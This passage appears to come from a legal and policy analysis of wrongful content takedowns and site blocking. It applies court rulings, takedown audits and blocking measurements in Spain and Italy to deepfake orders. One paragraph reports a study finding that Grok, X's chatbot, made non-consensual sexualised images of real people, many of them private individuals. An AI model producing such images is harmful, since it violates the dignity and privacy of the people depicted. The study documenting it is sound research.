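EU law forbids courts to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, an Austrian politician sued over an insulting Facebook post, and the CJEU (2019), the EU's highest court, had to decide whether Facebook could be ordered to remove similar posts without breaching that ban. It accepted orders against both identical and "equivalent" content, with worldwide effect if international law allows.

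Reed Smith (2019) explains that equivalent content must convey an essentially unchanged message and contain elements that the order specifies, such as the victim's name. It must not differ from the original in ways that require the platform to make "an independent assessment", so that software can do the searching. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalence "a vague concept", while others welcomed a ruling that did not make platforms search everything.

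The concept works for some new deepfakes. Suppose a court bans the investment advertisement and specifies Pike's face, the name of the scheme and the promised return. The swindler then generates a new video of her reading the same script in a different jacket. No frame matches the original, but software could check her face and a transcript against the order, and nobody would need to reconsider whether the message was unlawful.

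If the script changes too, the new version soon stops being equivalent to the advertisement. A deepfake of Pike accepting a bribe shares only her face with the advertisement, and an order that specified only her face would also cover her real speeches. The news report contains every specified element but conveys a different message. It should fall outside the order, since telling a warning from a fraud takes an independent assessment, but software that looks only for the elements would still flag it.

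Equivalence is harder to judge for deepfakes than for written insults because, as with India's blocking duty, it can depend on whether the person really said the words. If the court had banned a fake video of Pike calling her tax plan a con, and the corridor recording emerged a week later, the recording would match every element specified in the order. The platform would again need a detector or an investigation. An order against all future deepfakes of Pike therefore seems to go beyond what *Glawischnig-Piesczek* allows, although the ruling does not bind courts outside the EU.

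### Filters that cannot tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged an EU copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms screen uploads, arguing that algorithms would block lawful material before anyone saw it. The CJEU agreed that the rule restricts free expression but upheld it because of its safeguards, including a ban on measures that block lawful uploads. According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the court also saw no workable alternative to automatic filtering.

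The court repeated its earlier view that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate freedom of expression if it could block lawful communications. In *What happens next with upload filters in the EU*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reads this as limiting filters to clear infringements, and notes that the legal scholar Martin Husovec has questioned whether any filter can meet the standard. The court set no maximum error rate, but it cannot have required zero errors, since it upheld a law that depends on filters. Because the principle rests on a fundamental right rather than on copyright, it should also apply to deepfake filters, and one that deletes every news report about a fraud would be hard to defend.

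The two rulings are hard to apply together. The Polish ruling requires that a filter not block the news report, and this usually takes human judgement. But Stanford CIS (2019) argues that *Glawischnig-Piesczek* seems to prevent courts from ordering platforms to have employees review what their filters flag, because such an order would require an independent assessment. A platform may still choose to review the flags, but a court that wanted to protect the broadcaster might be unable to require it.

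## Test notices and audits of takedown requests

When a law relies on complaints, as the Take It Down Act does, the number of wrongful removals depends on how many complaints are wrong and how readily platforms accept them. Researchers have tested platforms by sending them invalid complaints, and have read samples of real complaints to estimate how many are valid. Most of this work concerns copyright. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who compiled a list of such studies for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, thinks this is probably because far more data is available on copyright takedowns than on other kinds.

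### False complaints about old books, 2003 and 2004

Three Oxford researchers ran an early test in July and November 2003. They put part of the free speech chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on one website in Britain and another in the United States, with a clear statement that the text was in the public domain. They complained to the companies hosting the two pages, writing from a free Hotmail address on behalf of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that the British company removed the page within 24 hours. The American company first asked the complainant for a declaration of good faith, which American copyright law requires, and the researchers stopped there because the declaration would have been fraudulent.

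The researchers concluded that American law made a false takedown much harder. One of them, Ahlert (2004), in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, criticised badly drafted rules for moving the whole burden of regulation onto "unaccountable actors". But the test covered only one company per country, so it cannot separate the effect of the law from the habits of the company. The researchers also found no evidence that anyone at the American company had looked at the page, so the company might have removed the text too if they had signed.

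Nas worked for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that ran a larger version in the summer of 2004. The group uploaded a text by the Dutch author Multatuli to ten internet providers. The opening line dated the text to 1871, and a line at the bottom stated that it was in the public domain. A few weeks later the group posed as the legal adviser to a fictitious society, again with a Hotmail address, and claimed the copyright.

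Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One removed it within three hours and admitted to the complainant that it normally required written proof. Another sent him the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which he had not requested. Two providers made him fill in a questionnaire about the alleged infringement. He added no new argument and gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall. Each provider then told its customer to take the page down within 48 hours.

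Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read it. Its lawyer wrote back to say when the author had died. UPC refused because it could not verify that the complainant represented anyone. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, which is weak evidence that it protected speech, since it would presumably have ignored a valid complaint as well.

The test's design made removal more likely than it would be in practice, because Bits of Freedom had decided the invented customer would never reply. One of the seven providers had said it would leave the dispute to the police or the courts if the customer claimed to have permission. Nas expected most real customers to either answer or take the material down themselves. In the case of Joan Pike, the comedian would probably answer a takedown warning within the hour, while whoever filmed the corridor recording might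 let it be removed in order to stay anonymous.

These results are dated. None of the ten Dutch providers explained on its website how to complain or how to respond to a complaint, which would be unusual for a large platform today. But the results still show that a provider can follow a procedure, including a questionnaire, without anyone checking whether the claim is true.

### False complaints in India and Israel

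Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent flawed notices to seven prominent search engines and hosts, varying them to find out at what point the companies would remove lawful material. India had just introduced rules that gave such companies 36 hours to act on a complaint from an affected person. In one notice, Dara asked a search engine to remove three links from its results for "online gambling", claiming that the linked pages encouraged gambling. According to Keller's summary, the requests became increasingly unreasonable, and some companies removed material that the requests had not targeted.

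Six of the seven companies over-complied. Dara inferred that some lacked the legal expertise to judge the notices, and that others had it but used it on the material that mattered most to them commercially. The theory of collateral censorship predicts this behavior when a platform has little stake in an item. The people who posted the material did not learn of the removals, because the rules did not require anyone to tell them.

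Dara did not name the companies or say how he had selected them, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how typical they were. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court later limited the duty to remove material to cases where a court or the government had demanded it. But the 2026 rules again give platforms as little as two hours to act on some private complaints. Dara thought that limited time and a lack of facts led companies to comply mechanically, and two hours allow much less investigation than 36.

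*Black Box Tinkering* (Perel and Elkin-Koren, 2017) extended the method in Israel by testing upload filtering as well as the response to complaints. According to the study's entry in the Copyright Evidence research catalogue, the team uploaded purpose-made material and tracked it through any filtering at upload, takedown notices, removal and the message to the uploader. Tracking an item this way can show whether software or a complaint caused its removal. A test that only sends complaints cannot show how much a site has already blocked.

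### Fake nudes on X, 2024

A platform under little legal pressure may instead leave up what it should remove. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X handled AI-made nude images at a time when no federal law required platforms to remove them. The researchers generated one image of each of five fictional women, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images. The researchers reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, and the 25 posts from the other five as copyright infringements. Each report came from an account in the name of the woman shown.

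X removed all 25 images reported under copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. Over the following three weeks, it removed none of the 25 images reported as non-consensual nudity. It also did not contact or penalise the accounts that had posted them, although its policy was to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of such an image.

The pictures were the same in both groups, so their content cannot explain the difference, but the two kinds of report also required different information. A copyright report had to include a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal statement. In a preliminary test, a short message had failed because X wanted more information. The form for non-consensual nudity required an official identity document, but the women in the pictures did not exist. An identity check could therefore account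 for some of the failures, though X sent no refusals or questions suggesting one. X also handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the images of one woman within minutes of each other. The 25 removals may therefore amount to only about five separate decisions, although all five were decisions to remove.

Li attributes the difference to the law. Copyright holders can sue a platform that ignores a valid notice, whereas the nudity policy was only X's own rule. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's conclusion that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". The audit strongly supports this for X in 2024. It covered only X and only images of young white women, so it does not show how other companies behaved or whether X treated other victims differently.

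The copyright half of the audit also tested false complaints, though Li and colleagues do not present it that way. The supposed photographers did not exist, their street addresses were random, and American law generally recognises no copyright in an image that AI has generated by itself. X accepted all 25 claims. It was right to remove pictures that the women shown had apparently not agreed to, but someone could presumably use the same form and the same invented details against a lawful picture.

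Before the main audit, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both. The Take It Down Act addresses this failure by requiring platforms to look for known identical copies.

### Reporting since the Take It Down Act took effect

The Act should have changed the result for X, because X now faces a federal penalty for ignoring complaints like those in the audit. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit and published the results since the platform duties began on 19 May 2026. The closest substitute is Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, for which staff checked the reporting forms of 16 services three times in the week before the deadline. They found some way to report synthetic intimate images on every service except Apple's App Store, and X's app had a specific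 option for reports under the Act. However, X also had a form in 2024 and removed nothing that was reported through it.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Indicator, thinks the Act's incentives push platforms to delete content without asking questions, which puts sex workers and trans people, among others, at risk. She also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the US administration, particularly X. If she is right, the same law could lead some platforms to remove legitimate content and others to leave up content they should remove.

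Platforms already hold figures that would resolve much of the uncertainty about takedown errors, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to publish these voluntarily by the end of 2026. They include the number of requests, the share a platform rejected as invalid, the average time to removal and the number of images it later restored. The number of restored images would give only a minimum for wrongful removals, because the Act does not guarantee uploaders an appeal.

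Reporting can also fail because there are too many images. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied about 50,000 public conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, generated a picture. In about 3% of them, Grok produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. Under the Act, each of them would have to report every new image separately. The paper also cites research by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums where people make such images.

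### Making platforms pay for wrongful removals

Test notices show what platforms do under existing incentives. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory experiment to find out whether different incentives would change the outcome. Some participants played platforms deciding whether to take items down, and others played the creators of those items. If a platform loses nothing by removing items wrongly, it does best by removing whatever attracts a complaint, and a creator who expects an objection to fail has little reason to make one.

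Fiala and Husovec added an independent body outside the platform, where a creator could challenge a removal by paying a deposit. If the challenge succeeded, the creator got the deposit back and the platform paid instead. This makes mistaken removals expensive for the platform and discourages creators from pursuing hopeless cases. According to Keller's summary, the mechanism discouraged blanket removal, led more creators to take part and significantly increased the number of correctly judged items.

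The threshold rule from the earlier calculations shows why payments to creators who win challenges could reduce wrongful removals. Suppose a platform loses $5 for each wrongful removal, and one miss in 100 leads to a penalty of $50,000, so a miss costs it $500 on average. The platform removes anything with more than a 5/505, or about 1%, chance of being in breach. If it also pays $100 whenever a creator wins a challenge, and half of the wrongly treated creators challenge and win, a wrongful removal costs it $55 on average. Its threshold then rises to 55/555, or about 10%.

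The effect depends heavily on how many wrongly treated creators complain. If only one in ten does, the average cost is $15 and the threshold is about 3%. Jon Penney's survey of internet users suggests that many people would not contest a removal they thought mistaken, and a deposit could deter still more. The effect also depends on the penalty for a miss. If every miss cost the full $50,000, the platform's threshold would stay near 0.1% even if half of the creators challenged successfully.

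Experimenters in a laboratory know which decisions are correct, but an outside body reviewing real removals may not. It could easily recognise the comedian's sketch of Pike as parody, yet it might be no better than the platform at telling whether the corridor recording is real. If it wrongly upheld the recording's removal, the person who filmed Pike would lose the deposit as well as the video.

### Audits of real copyright notices

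False test notices show how a platform treats a bad complaint, which matters little if bad complaints are rare. Several teams have therefore examined real complaints. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) report the largest of these audits in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests in Lumen, a public archive to which companies send copies of the requests they receive. The requests were made over six months, mostly to Google's web search. They and a team of graduate law researchers examined the sample by hand.

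In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Across the whole archive for those months, that would come to about 4.5 million requests. Altogether, 28.4% of requests were questionable. Some did not adequately identify the work or the infringing material, and others named websites that had already closed. About one in fourteen targeted copying that might have been legal as fair use.

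All the requests in this sample appeared to come from automated systems, so they are more relevant to orders against deepfakes than the complaints in the other audits. The two percentages also correspond to the two questions in Pike's case, since software that searches for copies of a film can find the right film in about 96% of requests and still send many that are legally doubtful.

People made mistakes more often than the software did. In another sample, drawn from requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses mostly acted for themselves, 70% of requests raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. About 36% of the remaining requests raised such questions.

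Two other audits, which Keller summarises, show how much the results depend on who sends the requests. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter examined copyright removals from Google's services in 2006 and found significant questions about the validity of 31%. Disputes between competitors accounted for 55% of the notices, so some businesses may have used copyright to hide a rival from search results. This audit covered only requests that Google had accepted, so it comes closer to counting wrongful removals than an audit of all requests would.

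Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) studied takedown requests to Google's web search concerning 9,890 addresses on Israel's .il domain. Two thirds of the requests were about damage to somebody's reputation, not copyright, and came mostly from a single abusive sender. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringements, 5% identified uses that were probably lawful, and the rest were uncertain. These figures suggest that ordinary copyright owners, many of them software companies in this case, seldom target lawful uses. But clear infringements made up only about 30% of all the requests.

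| Audit | Requests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urban and Quilter (2006) | Copyright removals that Google had accepted | 31% raised significant questions |
| Urban and colleagues, web search | Random sample from over 108 million automated requests | 4.2% missed their target; 28.4% questionable in all |
| Urban and colleagues, image search | Random sample, mostly from individuals and small businesses | 70% raised serious questions; about 36% without one sender |
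| Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) | Requests about 9,890 Israeli addresses | 66% not about copyright; of the rest, at least 88% clearly valid |

One determined person sent most of the invalid requests in two of these four samples. An order for one politician could produce the same pattern, because her office would be the main source of complaints. Nearly all the requests would be valid if her staff reported only frauds, but most might be invalid if they reported every unflattering clip. An average across copyright senders is of little use in predicting which would happen.

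### Objections to the audits

Critics of Urban and colleagues objected that the data came mainly from Google, which had also helped pay for the work, and that a questionable request is not necessarily wrong. The reliance on Google's data does limit what the figures cover. Google's web search receives enormous numbers of automated requests, but the team's interviews and surveys of nearly three dozen companies and notice senders suggested that most online services still received few requests and had people review them. The rate at those services could be higher or lower than 28.4%.

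Urban and colleagues say their data was narrow because companies and copyright holders had been reluctant to release their notices. They also say that neither Google nor the other funder directed the research or reviewed the results before publication. They revised their report in March 2017, adding two appendices and some corrections, and published a detailed response to their critics that year. Keller found the response very persuasive, though her years of handling removals at Google may make her more sympathetic than most readers.

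The second objection is sound but incomplete. A request that raises a fair-use question may prove valid in court, and a request that describes the work badly may still target a pirated film. The 28.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of wrongful removals. It is not an upper limit either, because a reader cannot always tell from a notice that the sender has lied about owning the work. The 4.2% figure is much more reliable, since the reviewers could compare the named work with the targeted material.

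The audits also count requests rather than removals. Google may have refused some of the requests in the archive, and when it accepts one, it removes a search result, but the page usually stays online. The IPKat's *Tilting Perspectives 2017* (2017) reports a conference talk in which Bar-Ziv said that the link was still online in 85% of the cases she had examined, and that only 5% had been taken down. A speaker whose page disappears from Google loses most of the audience that searches for it but can still send people the address, unlike someone whose video a platform has deleted.

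Keller also notes a bias in what researchers choose to study. Many people who study takedowns care particularly about free expression, so they look for lawful material that was removed. She hopes for more data from people with the opposite concern, such as victims of defamation. The audit of X is the clearest example here of what such research can find.

Researchers at the Citizens and Technology Lab and Citizen Lab analysed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received copyright takedown requests, and found that the accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterwards. If a request was invalid, the lost tweets are a further harm from the mistake that a count of removed items omits. The researchers did not analyse the content of the tweets, so some of the lost tweets may have been infringing.

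Newer official data has not made such audits much easier. EU law requires platforms to disclose their moderation in both published reports and a central database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the two for removals that followed outside complaints, and finds that they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Snapchat and LinkedIn recorded far more of these removals in the database than in their reports, while YouTube and Pinterest recorded far more in their reports. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of a platform's removals were wrong until its two totals agree.

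### Deleted comments and house rules

Researchers can start from deleted content instead of complaints. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, did this in a 2024 study of comments deleted from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Its legal reviewers judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and the platform.

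These figures are far higher than any in the copyright audits, but they measure the share of deleted comments that were lawful, which is not an error rate. Keller and Leerssen, in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, distinguish takedowns that the law requires from those that platforms carry out voluntarily. A platform may forbid spam, nudity or insults that are legal, and deleting a comment under such a rule is not an error by the platform's own standard.

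An outsider usually cannot tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter deleted a comment. Fontana and colleagues similarly could not retrieve the images from 1,436 of 51,477 conversations on X. Either users or X's moderators had probably removed them, but only removals by moderators would count as enforcement.

The distinction matters for broad orders because a platform can comply by changing its own rules. Pike's platform could forbid all realistic AI videos of politicians, labelled or not. Removing the comedian's sketch would then be correct under the new rule, and a report like Meta's, which measures whether removals followed company policy, would not count it as a mistake. The comedian and the audience would still lose as much as before. An audit would therefore have to compare removals with the order itself and record whether the platform adopted its rule because of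 the order.

### From complaints to detectors

These studies all examine complaints and how companies respond to them, so they apply most directly to duties that work through complaints, such as those in the Take It Down Act and the original Sadhguru order. Under such duties, the evidence gives good reason to expect wrongful removals when companies face a penalty for ignoring a complaint and nobody has to check it. When there is no penalty, it gives good reason to expect companies to miss material they should remove. The studies don't provide a reliable rate for either error, because the tests were small and the audit results depended heavily on who was complaining.

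Test notices and audits of takedown requests are much less informative about India's duty to block unlawful synthetic media, which requires the platform itself to find the items. In a complaint, someone with an honest or dishonest motive explains what is allegedly wrong with an item. A detector supplies only a score, which doesn't reflect a complainant's motives but also doesn't show whether the woman in a picture consented to it.

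The 4.2% is the share of requests sent that were misdirected, so it cannot serve as a detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent pages checked that the software wrongly flags. If the copyright senders' software had searched ten billion pages to produce those 108 million requests, the 4.5 million misdirected ones would mean that it had wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent page in 2,000.

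The audit of X has some bearing on automatic enforcement because Li and colleagues waited between 10 and 19 days before reporting any images, to give X time to find them by itself. All 50 were still online after the wait. A synthetic-media detector might have recognised them as AI-made, but X allows consensual adult images, and nothing in these images showed whether the women had consented.

Researchers could adapt this waiting period to measure a platform's detector from outside. They would post authentic recordings, labelled parodies and harmful fakes from similar accounts, report none of them, and count how many of each disappeared. Li and colleagues avoided harming anyone by depicting people who did not exist. That would not work for an order about a real minister, because the platform's software would look for her face, so researchers would have to publish fakes of her to test it.

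## Measurements of site blocking

Outsiders can study site blocking without posting anything. Recent studies of Spain and Italy identified the addresses that internet providers had blocked under orders against illegal football streams, and the other sites that used those addresses. These orders work much like the dynamic injunctions against deepfakes.

### Why one block can disable thousands of websites

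Suppose the court in Joan Pike's case also orders internet providers to block the website where the swindler sells his investment scheme. Computers find a website through its IP address, a number that identifies a server. The swindler's hosting company keeps his site at the same address as the sites of a bakery, a clinic and thousands of other customers. A browser specifies which site to load only after it connects to the server, so a provider that drops all traffic to the address also blocks its subscribers from the bakery's site, the clinic's and all the others.

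Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that fewer than 0.2% of domains (website names) ending in .com, .net or .org had an IP address to themselves, compared with 9% of the million most popular domains. In *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking*, Van der Sar reports from the same study that just ten addresses serve more than 80 million domains. One of the researchers works for Cloudflare, which delivers many customers' websites from shared addresses and has fought address blocks in court. However, the domain counts come from a public database and the team's own lookups.

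Blocking by name is usually more precise, because browsers normally send the site's name where the internet provider can read it. But a newer technique called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name, and the Spanish football league LaLiga cited this in court as an obstacle.

In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court struck down the Pennsylvania law behind the roughly 400 blocking demands that Kreimer describes. Providers had mostly complied by blocking addresses. The court found that they had cut off more than a million innocent websites to block fewer than 400 with child abuse images.

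### Spain's match-day blocks

On 18 December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spanish internet providers to block addresses linked to pirated LaLiga broadcasts during matches. LaLiga obtained the order together with Telefónica's broadcasting arm, and Telefónica is also one of the providers that must obey it. According to TorrentFreak's *RootedCON*, the judgment lets LaLiga tell providers what to block, including shared services such as Cloudflare if LaLiga considers this necessary. The league's president reportedly said that about 3,000 addresses are blocked every weekend.

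The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, studied the blocks between 1 January and 1 June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. Volunteers in Spain run OONI's app, which tries to connect to a list of websites and records the results. OONI counted an address as blocked on a Spanish network if volunteers tried it at least twice within an hour and more than 90% of the attempts failed. To exclude servers that were down, it also required more than five attempts from Frankfurt, of which fewer than 1% failed.

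OONI had clearer evidence on the network of one provider, Digi. Something on that network intercepted the connection and presented a false security certificate instead of the website's own, so a single observation was enough to establish interference.

OONI found 7,441 blocked addresses. It then looked up the addresses of 9.2 million popular domains, and 554,507 of those domains had used at least one blocked address during the block. Cloudflare's main network accounted for 90.4% of these 554,507 domains.

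| Network | Blocked addresses | Affected domains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloudflare, main network | 2,218 | 501,305 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare London | 2 | 18,021 |
| Amazon, main network | 4,286 | 11,647 |

A few of the blocked addresses hosted most of the affected domains, so the number of addresses is a poor measure of the damage. OONI found 7,334 of the 7,441 blocked addresses through the false certificates on Digi, and those addresses hosted only 10,759 domains. The other 107 must therefore account for at least 543,000 domains, or 98% of the total. During most matches, several networks blocked between four and 20 addresses in an hour, which affected more than 400,000 domains.

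The 554,507 domains were not all unreachable at once, or on every network. The figure includes partly blocked domains, which had at least one address that OONI had not found to be blocked. Visitors could still reach some of these, but OONI had not tested all their addresses, so others may have been completely blocked. Some of the domains were pirate sites that LaLiga meant to block. OONI lists many unrelated ones, including the Australian Senate, Goodreads and several branches of Amnesty International, but it did not sort the whole list into lawful and unlawful sites.

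OONI reports that 5.8% of the domains it tested were affected, although 554,507 out of 9.2 million is about 6.0%. Rounding the 9.2 million does not fully explain the gap, but the gap is too small to change the conclusion. There is more uncertainty about the period before 4 May, when OONI began looking up the domains. For earlier months it used the first available lookup, which assumes that few sites had changed address since January.

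Other weaknesses probably made the count too low, since OONI could not detect a block on an address no volunteer had tested. Cloudflare paid for part of the research, though OONI says it worked independently. LaLiga has questioned the methodology.

Most providers started blocking shortly before kick-off and stopped soon after the final whistle, so each interruption was short, but the blocks returned almost every match weekend. On Telefónica's network alone, OONI recorded 144 one-hour periods in which the blocks affected more than 400,000 domains.

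A count of blocked domains also does not show how many people in Spain wanted to visit them. Few people there probably needed the Australian Senate's website during a match, but a block can badly harm a business that relies on the blocked service. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) reports that a consultant lost access to his business for 115 hours. The blocks can also harm the company that asked for them. *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* (Van der Sar) reports that in November 2026 they made the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet service, unreachable.

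### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy gives providers less time to act and keeps its blocks in place for much longer. Under a 2023 law, an authorised rights holder submits an IP address or domain name, with evidence of an illegal stream, to a platform called Piracy Shield. Italian internet providers then have 30 minutes to block that address or domain. The platform stores the evidence, but neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator in charge of the system, checks it before the block takes effect.

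AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses and has reportedly refused several requests for it. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Twente, therefore used a list leaked on the software site GitHub. Its page described the list as randomly generated, so the researchers had to establish whether it was genuine.

AGCOM has a website where people can look up one address at a time. The researchers checked the first 7,624 addresses there by hand and used a similar page run by Infotech, an Italian provider, for the rest. They confirmed that providers had blocked all 10,918 addresses on the leaked list at some point and were still blocking 10,766 of them on 4 June 2025. Infotech's total for that day was 10,835 blocked addresses, so the leaked list missed very few addresses that were still blocked. It may omit some early blocks.

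The team next searched for other websites at the blocked addresses. They found 7,114 domain names that the blocks affected wholly or partly, although no rights holder had listed them. Of these, 1,931 responded when tested. The researchers reviewed them by hand and judged 510 unrelated to streaming and 617 related, but could not classify the other 804. The unrelated sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery in Italy, and 19 Albanian sites at a single address.

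Blocks on just 131 addresses, about 1.2% of the list, caused 508 of the 510 cases. Most blocked addresses therefore had no confirmed innocent site sharing them at the time. The true number of affected sites is probably higher, because the researchers could not see every domain and could not classify many of the sites they found. They worked from outside Italy to comply with Italian law, so they inferred that Italians could not reach these sites instead of testing it directly.

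Some of these sites may never have shared an address with a pirate. Hosting companies pass addresses from one customer to the next, and Piracy Shield's blocks last almost indefinitely, according to *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, a summary by Prado, one of the researchers. Sommese and colleagues found 451 addresses that had been leased after they were blocked and were still blocked. In a separate case, a Portuguese hosting company was renting a blocked address from Hetzner. The company noticed that its emails to Italian customers were failing and asked Hetzner for a new address, unaware that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one. Sommese and colleagues calculated that affected domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

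A block on a domain name can also be too broad. On 19 October 2024, a rights holder requested a block on drive.usercontent.google.com, which Google Drive and YouTube rely on. Both services went down in Italy for several hours, and some effects lasted into the next day because computers store the results of earlier lookups.

When Piracy Shield launched in February 2024, it had no procedure for asking AGCOM to lift a block. A change in the law that October introduced one, with a five-day limit, and required owners to show that nothing illegal was taking place. But owners can't contest a block they don't know about, and AGCOM's lookup page did not appear until 2025.

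By June 2025, AGCOM had lifted 56% of the list's blocks on domain names but only 1.4% of those on IP addresses. Neither percentage is an error rate. The platform could initially hold only 18,000 names, and Sommese and colleagues think AGCOM removed old ones mainly to make room.

### Whether blocking reduces piracy

Football leagues have a better case for fast blocking than most copyright holders, because a live match loses much of its value at the final whistle. LaLiga estimates that illegal broadcasts cost Spanish clubs between €600 million and €700 million a year. Sommese and colleagues cite a different LaLiga estimate, about €200 million. Even an accurate estimate of losses would not show how much money blocking could recover, because some people who watch pirated matches would not pay for a subscription.

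LaLiga also argues that milder methods have failed. According to Piracy Monitor's *Spain*, the league notifies technology companies before it requests a block, and a study by the consultancy Grant Thornton found that only 11% of notices led to a suspension. In a 2023 paper summarised by OONI, the EU's intellectual property office accepts that address blocking may be the only practical option when a hosting company refuses to cooperate. But it also recommends excluding addresses known to be shared and blocking only during the live event. Spain blocks only during live events but does not exclude known shared addresses, and Italy has departed from both recommendations.

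LaLiga has claimed that its blocks cut piracy by 40% to 60% without affecting legitimate services. OONI's results contradict the claim about legitimate services, which is a reason to be cautious about the piracy figure. To check that figure, outsiders would need to know how LaLiga measured illegal viewing and whether it could detect viewers who had moved to new streams.

The Italian data suggests that operators move to new addresses after being blocked. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address not on the list. Some of these changes may have been routine, and the data doesn't show how many people continued to watch.

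An earlier Dutch study that Sommese and colleagues cite found that blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, did not reduce the share of the population using it. Blocking could have more effect on live football, because a viewer who spends twenty minutes looking for a new stream misses part of the match, while someone who wants a film can look for another copy tomorrow. Blocking may reduce illegal viewing of live matches substantially, but neither LaLiga's claim nor the data on evasion shows by how much.

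### The Spanish court challenges

Cloudflare and RootedCON, an association that organises a cybersecurity conference, asked the Barcelona court to annul its blocking order, but the court refused in March 2025. LALIGA's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that the challengers had not proved, identified or quantified any damage, or asked to submit evidence of it. The original order was based partly on the view that the blocks would not harm third parties, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. Cloudflare replied that the court had not addressed the harm to innocent websites and their users.

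The court ruled more than a year before OONI finished collecting its data, so it never considered those measurements. Spain's Constitutional Court has not examined them either. On 27 November 2026, it declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it saw no special constitutional significance in the case. Van der Sar adds in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that Spanish news sites report the same outcome for Cloudflare. The decision on RootedCON's appeal did not settle whether the blocks are lawful and proportionate. The challengers may still be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, and the blocks continue in the meantime.

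LaLiga's legal department says the blocks are not indiscriminate, because they apply only to addresses that technical evidence has linked to illegal broadcasts. In a statement published as Jot Down Sport's *RECTIFICACIÓN de la Liga Nacional de Fútbol Profesional* (2026), it adds that no owner of a blocked domain has proved any harm. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that there was none, because a foreign charity that loses its Spanish visitors for two hours on a Saturday has little reason to hire a lawyer in Barcelona, even if hundreds of thousands of other sites are in the same position.

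### Coarse targeting and mistaken detection

Most of the measured damage in Spain and Italy comes from coarse targeting. Even if LaLiga identified every pirate stream correctly, its blocks would still cut off the other sites at the same address. There may be some misidentification too. El Folio's *Proton denuncia 217.000 entradas de LaLiga, incluido su logo* (2026) reports that Proton, a VPN provider, alleges that LaLiga's blocking entries included Proton's own logo. LaLiga denies the allegation.

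OONI's 5.8% and the 510 confirmed sites in Italy cannot be used to estimate a detector's false-positive rate or the share of removals that are wrongful. Both results depend heavily on how hosting companies assign addresses, which has no counterpart in a detector. When a detector misclassifies Pike's corridor recording as a deepfake, the error affects only that video. If a platform deletes the fraudulent advertisement, the other videos on the same server stay up.

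Site blocking is a closer comparison when a platform acts against whole accounts. The Sadhguru injunction requires platforms to disable accounts that the plaintiffs name. If a comedian's channel contained one forbidden deepfake and 200 ordinary sketches, disabling the channel would remove the sketches too. The number of lawful videos lost would depend on what such channels contain, so the percentages from Spain and Italy would not help estimate it either.

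A French case shows how a blocklist can grow after a court delegates additions to it. A Paris court ordered services that look up website addresses to block six domains that streamed pirated tennis. Van der Sar reports in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* that the list has since grown to 118 domains and that none have been removed. The US government had already seized one of them, and two now belong to TorrentFreak, the news site that published the article. Most of the additions may have been correct, but some domains stayed on the list after the reason for blocking them had gone.

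| Feature | Evidence from site blocking | Possible parallel for synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
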